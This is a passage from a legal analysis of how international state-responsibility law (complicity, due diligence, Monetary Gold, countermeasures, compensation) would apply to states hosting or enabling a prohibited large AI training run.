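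According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the Commission's commentary, it is enough that the help contributed significantly to the act, even if it was not essential. Fifty thousand chips for 90 days would easily qualify, but only if H supplied them. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the Court explained that complicity always requires some positive action, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing. Leaving the letter of day 20 unanswered is therefore not assistance, but renting out chips from a state-owned data center is, and approving a new power line for the run probably is too.

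H must also have known what D was doing. The Court required full awareness when it rejected Bosnia's complicity claim. Lawyers disagree about whether H must also have intended to help D break its promise. Article 16 does not mention intention, but the commentary requires the assisting state to help with the intention that the act be committed.

Nolte and Aust (2009) favored requiring intent, because states cooperate constantly and might stop if each had to answer for whatever its partners did with the help. Moynihan (2016) tried to reconcile the two positions, arguing that a state has the necessary intent if it knows, or is virtually certain, that its help will serve an unlawful act, whatever it hoped to gain. In Moynihan's view, a state that deliberately avoids credible evidence of illegality should be treated as having known. The paper is about armed conflict and counterterrorism, where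 the same problem arises. In 2003, for example, several states outside the coalition let the forces invading Iraq use their airspace or territory.

Moynihan's position suits data centers better. H will rarely care whether D keeps its promises, because H wants the rent. If intent meant purpose, H could read D's plan in full, supply the chips and escape responsibility by showing that it acted for the money.

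Article 16 does not make H responsible if the firm acted privately, because the firm is not a state and its training run is not a state's wrongful act. D may have failed to supervise the firm, but H's chips did not contribute to that failure. The result might differ if H had agreed with D to keep the data center's records from the other parties, since that would help D hide its failure. Just Security considered a similar problem, whether Article 16 extends to a state that helps an armed group. Extending it to states that help companies would be a larger step, because armed groups have at least some obligations under the law of war, and the firm has none under the AI agreement.

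The rule also does not apply if H has not joined the treaty. H could then lawfully have carried out the run itself, so the second condition of article 16 is not met. The Commission included that condition so that states could not use the rule to impose their treaties on states that had not joined them.

That leaves a narrow case in which both states are parties, D is behind the run, and H knowingly supplies the means. H would then usually have broken its own duties under the agreement, which would be easier to prove than its assistance to D. The remedies against an assisting state are also more limited, as the Nuhanovic Foundation notes in its summary of Moynihan's paper, because that state is responsible only for its part in another state's act.

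### The provider's home state

Suppose the data center's operator has its headquarters in a third state, P. A complaining state has little basis for a claim against P under the Corfu Channel rule, because the chips are not on P's territory. It may have a stronger claim under the no-harm rule, because P has jurisdiction over the parent company. If engineers at the headquarters can suspend the job remotely, P can stop the run without sending anyone to H. The law is less clear on how far a state must use its power over a parent company to supervise subsidiaries abroad.

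P may also know more than H. The headquarters might hold billing records that connect the five shell companies, while the local office in H sees five separate customers. In that case, P should have known of the run, and H could say it had no reason to know.

An AI agreement should therefore name the provider's home state. A duty limited to each state's own territory would not cover P, and neither would a nationality rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers only natural persons. P could require its cloud companies to report very large orders abroad, and then pass the reports on to the host. It would not need to police every foreign data center.

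### Treating a careless state as the author of the run

Under existing law, H is responsible only for its own failure, not for the run itself. Luke Chircop's 2018 proposal would change this by treating harmful cyber operations as a state's own acts if the state had not exercised due diligence against them. Mackenzie-Gray Scott made a similar proposal that is not limited to cyberspace in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (2021).

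Mackenzie-Gray Scott pointed out that the Commission had considered due diligence as a possible secondary rule for decades while drafting its Articles. It left due diligence out, although it had built several other provisions by generalizing from primary rules. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would use the same method for due diligence, drawing on its use in several areas of international and domestic law. In an early example from 1913, the British Foreign Office instructed its consuls that a government was not liable for damage by insurgents it could not control, unless it had been negligent and might have prevented the damage.

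The proposal would make a large difference if H had joined an agreement that only forbade the parties' own training. At present, a careless H probably has not breached such an agreement, but if its carelessness made the run H's own act, it would be in breach from day 58. Compensation would also be easier to obtain, because a court would ask what the run had caused rather than what H's inaction had caused. The proposal would make no difference if H had never joined, because the run would count as H's act but would not break any promise H had made.

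One objection to the rule is that it would put a government that misplaced a letter in the same position as one that ordered the run. Another is that states have not accepted it, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott presented it as a direction for practice to take. The rule may also be unnecessary. Some states had argued that private emissions are not attributable to governments. In paragraph 428 of the climate opinion (in the text circulated by the United Nations), the Court held that states have a duty to regulate private actors and are responsible for failing to do so, so the question of attributing private conduct does not arise. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, called this duty the "golden thread" of the opinion.

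A clause requiring H to regulate data centers would achieve most of the proposal's purpose without the fiction that H trained the model. The proposal would mainly make up for a badly drafted agreement, and rewriting the agreement seems more realistic than changing the general rules of attribution.

### Several states and one injury

If D ordered the run and H ignored the warning, both may be responsible. Under article 47, where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may claim against each of them but may not recover more than it lost. D's order and H's inaction are two separate wrongful acts that contribute to one injury. In paragraph 431 of the climate opinion, the Court allowed separate claims in that situation too and saw no need for the claimant to pursue every responsible state.

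The amount each state must pay is harder to determine. Suppose that criminals use the model against a foreign hospital system, the losses come to $500 million, and a court finds that H's negligence was a sufficient cause. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay for all the damage although somebody else may have laid the mines. If a court followed that case, H would owe the whole $500 million and could then try to recover a share from D. But in its 2022 judgment on what Uganda owed the Congo for the war of 1998 to 2003, the Court said that when an injury has several causes, each actor should sometimes bear responsibility for only part of it. If a court put H's share at a fifth, H would owe $100 million, and the victims would not recover the other $400 million unless D paid it.

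The second approach is fairer to a host that was merely slow, but the first is better for victims and gives H a strong reason to find out who its customers are.

### When the directing state is not in court

The International Court of Justice can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so a claim against the host state may fail because that state has not. Even if it has, the directing state's absence can prevent a judgment. Under the 1954 *Monetary Gold* case, the Court will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of a state that is not a party to the case.

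German forces took the gold from Rome in 1943, and an arbitrator later found that it belonged to Albania. France, Britain and the United States, which controlled it, had agreed that Britain should receive it toward the compensation Albania still owed from *Corfu Channel*, unless Italy or Albania went to court. Italy did, arguing that Albania owed it compensation for nationalizing a bank. The Court could not accept Italy's claim without first deciding that Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not agreed to take part. Because Albania's responsibility would have been "the very subject-matter of the decision", the Court declined to rule on the claim.

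Lawyers call this the *Monetary Gold* rule. The Court applied it again in 1995, when it declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia on the seabed near East Timor. To judge Australia, the Court would first have had to decide whether Indonesia was entitled to make the treaty. But the rule does not bar a case merely because other states were involved. In 1992 the Court let Nauru's case against Australia over phosphate mining proceed, although Britain and New Zealand had shared the administration of the island, because it could judge Australia without first judging them.

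For H, the result depends on what the claimant accuses it of:

| Claim against H | What the court must first decide about D | If D has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| H did not take the measures the agreement required | Nothing | The case can go ahead |
| H did not act against a serious danger to other states | Nothing | The case can go ahead |
| H helped D to break the agreement (article 16) | That D broke it | The Court must decline |
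| H never joined, but knowingly let D break the agreement from its territory | That D broke it | The Court must decline |

The last claim is the strongest one against a host that never signed the agreement, so the rule is a serious obstacle. H would also have to consent to the case, and a state that has stayed out of the agreement has no particular reason to do so.

Negotiators can solve part of the problem by having every party to the agreement accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about it. Claimants could then sue D and H together if both had joined it. The *Monetary Gold* rule applies only to courts, so a state can still accuse H publicly, negotiate with it or take measures of its own.

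### Ending the breach and repairing its effects

If H is in breach on day 70, it must first end the breach by having the chips switched off. It may also have to repeal any rules that allowed the run, such as a decree exempting the site from inspection. These obligations apply even if the run caused no damage. If circumstances require, H must also give assurances that the breach will not happen again, and a licensing law with a budget for inspectors would be more convincing than a promise. H's duty under the agreement continues despite the breach, so it must still stop any later prohibited run.

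After day 90 there is no run left to stop, and other states will care mostly about the model. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation as far as possible. H could order the provider to erase every copy of the model and every saved stage of training from the provider's data centers, but it could not erase copies on the firm's servers in D. If D were also responsible, restitution might require it to have the model deleted, although nobody has a reliable way to prove that no copy survives.

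Satisfaction covers injuries that money cannot measure. It can be an apology or a court's declaration that the state broke the law. Albania received only such a declaration for the British minesweeping in its waters. Even a declaration alone against H could matter to chip suppliers and to governments deciding whether to trust H with another large data center.

### Countermeasures

An injured state can also put pressure on H directly. It can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits in response to another state's breach. For example, if a trade treaty obliged the injured state to let H buy AI chips, it could suspend those sales until H stopped the run. If it had no such obligation, it could refuse to sell without showing that H had done anything wrong.

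Under articles 49 to 53, the injured state must first call on H to comply. It must normally also announce the measure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate and as far as possible reversible, and it must end once H has met its obligations. It may not involve force, so these articles would not justify bombing the data center.

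A remote operation to disable the chips is a harder case, and H's responsibility matters here even before anyone claims compensation. If H had ignored a clear warning, the injured state could try to defend the operation as a countermeasure. But countermeasures are lawful only against a state in breach, and H would probably not be in breach if the firm had deceived competent inspectors. The operation would then violate H's rights, and the other parties would have to ask H to switch off the chips. That seems the right result, since a careful host would probably agree within hours.

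### Which states may complain

A training run might not injure any state in particular. Article 42 partly covers this case. If a state owes an obligation to a group of states, every member counts as injured when a breach radically changes all of their positions with respect to further performance of the obligation. The Commission's standard example is a disarmament treaty, under which each party gives up weapons only because the others do.

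A compute limit works in much the same way. Each government holds back its own companies on the understanding that other governments are doing so too. On this argument, every party could claim as an injured state and use countermeasures, even if the model never harmed anyone. H could reply that one run slightly over the limit hardly changes every party's position, but this reply would be weaker for a run far above it.

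States that are not injured may still be able to complain. In paragraphs 440 to 442 of the climate opinion, the Court held that each state owes the duty to protect the climate system to all other states, which makes it an obligation *erga omnes*. Any state may invoke a breach of the customary duty, and any party to the climate treaties may invoke a breach of the treaty obligations, which are owed to all the parties. Foster noted that scholars regard the holding on the customary duty as new, because the Court had never before accepted that any state may invoke responsibility for breach of an obligation *erga omnes*.

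An AI agreement would probably be a treaty of the second kind. The Court relied on the climate treaties' description of climate change as a common concern of humankind and on their call for a global response. Negotiators could put similar words in the AI agreement's preamble, or provide that any party may bring a claim.

The Court's reasoning is harder to apply to a host that has not joined. The Court based the customary part of its holding on every state's common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. H's data center is on H's own land, and an attack on one country's hospitals mainly concerns that country. The strongest argument for letting any state complain would be that a danger to human survival concerns everyone at least as much as the climate does. Even if that argument succeeded, the complaining state would still have to show that H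 had a duty.

An uninjured state may ask H to stop, to give assurances and to compensate the victims, but it may not claim money for itself. This limit matters little during the run, when other states most want it stopped. The Articles leave open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission added obligations *erga omnes* to its program on July 30, 2026, and appointed Masahiko Asada to lead the work.

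### Why compensation is hard to win

Bosnia proved before the International Court of Justice that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but it received no compensation. Compensation requires a causal link between the breach and the harm, so the Court would have had to conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide by doing what the law required. The Court could not conclude this from the evidence, so it treated its declaration of the breach as the appropriate remedy.

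The same problem would arise in almost any claim for compensation against H. Suppose that H should have stopped the run on day 30, when it had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm could have copied the unfinished model to an equally large site abroad and finished it in another 60 days. If criminals later used the model against a hospital, H could argue that the criminals would have had the model anyway. This argument may well defeat the claim, though it does not excuse the breach. The claimant would also have to show that the attack would not have succeeded with another model.

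*Corfu Channel* had the opposite result because a timely warning would have kept the ships out of the minefield. The closest equivalent would be if an unfinished model running on the chips in H attacked the hospital on day 50, a month after H had received a detailed warning. Cutting the power would have prevented the attack, so H could not easily argue that the damage would have happened anyway.

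A court could also shift the burden of proof. In the 2022 case between the Congo and Uganda, the Court made Uganda show that its failures had *not* caused particular injuries in Ituri, the district it had occupied. The Court relied on the special duties of an occupying power, which H does not have, though a claimant might argue that H controls its territory at least as firmly. In the climate opinion, the Court confirmed that a state is not excused from paying merely because its conduct was one of several causes. Where the amount of damage is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a round sum based on fairness. None of these rules helps a claimant who cannot connect H's inaction to the damage.

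The International Law Commission is now working on compensation as a separate topic. Paparinskis's 2024 proposal, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, starts from the *Factory at Chorzów* case of the 1920s, under which the responsible state must pay what restitution would have been worth and cover any remaining loss. Almost a century after that case, Shao still found the general rules "strikingly thin and abstract" in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*. Paparinskis introduced a first report on July 7, 2026, and summed up the debate a week later. The Commission's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2026) lists no final outcome yet.

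In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, Oyarzábal (2026) observed that tribunals have variously required a "sufficient causal link", foreseeability or a "proximate cause", and asked the Commission to explain when each factor governs. He also argued that the test for causation depends on the obligation breached. The 2001 commentary already lists, as one possible factor, whether the harm fell within the purpose of the rule. If negotiators wrote that hosts must prevent prohibited training *in order to* prevent attacks with the resulting models, a claimant would have a better argument that the host state, H, owes compensation for such attacks.

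Oyarzábal supported a safeguard against crippling awards. Such a safeguard could matter a great deal to a small host facing a claim for a catastrophe. He was also concerned about interest. In one investment case, a tribunal awarded about $16 million for a property that had been worth $4.15 million when Costa Rica expropriated it 22 years earlier. He listed as unsettled whether an uninjured state may seek compensation on behalf of an injured one. If it may not, a poor country whose hospitals had suffered might have to bring the case alone.

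### Paying victims without proving a state at fault

State responsibility would leave many victims with nothing, including those harmed even though H had been careful. Tran (2026) argued in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that work on AI governance has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens afterward, especially when the harm crosses borders. Tran compared how governments and insurers deal with vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage, and drew several design principles from the comparison.

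Strict liability requires payment for harm without proof of carelessness. Channeling directs all claims to one designated party, so victims need not work out who was at fault. Under the nuclear liability conventions, that party is the plant's operator. For a training run, it could be the firm training the model or the data center's operator. The firm makes the important decisions about the model, but the data center's operator is easier to find and has buildings that a court can seize.

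Tran also considered pooled funds, which pay victims when no single company can. Suppose an AI agreement charged each very large training run 1% of its computing cost. The run in H would contribute about $2.2 million, and twenty such runs would raise $43 million, less than a tenth of the losses in the hospital example. The fund would need a much higher charge, or governments willing to cover the largest losses, as some do for nuclear accidents.

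Tran did not propose a particular institution and doubted that governments competing over AI would easily agree on one. The difficulty is greatest for the run in the worked case, because a firm that hides its training will not pay the charge. Companies that obey the limit would then pay for the damage done by those that break it.
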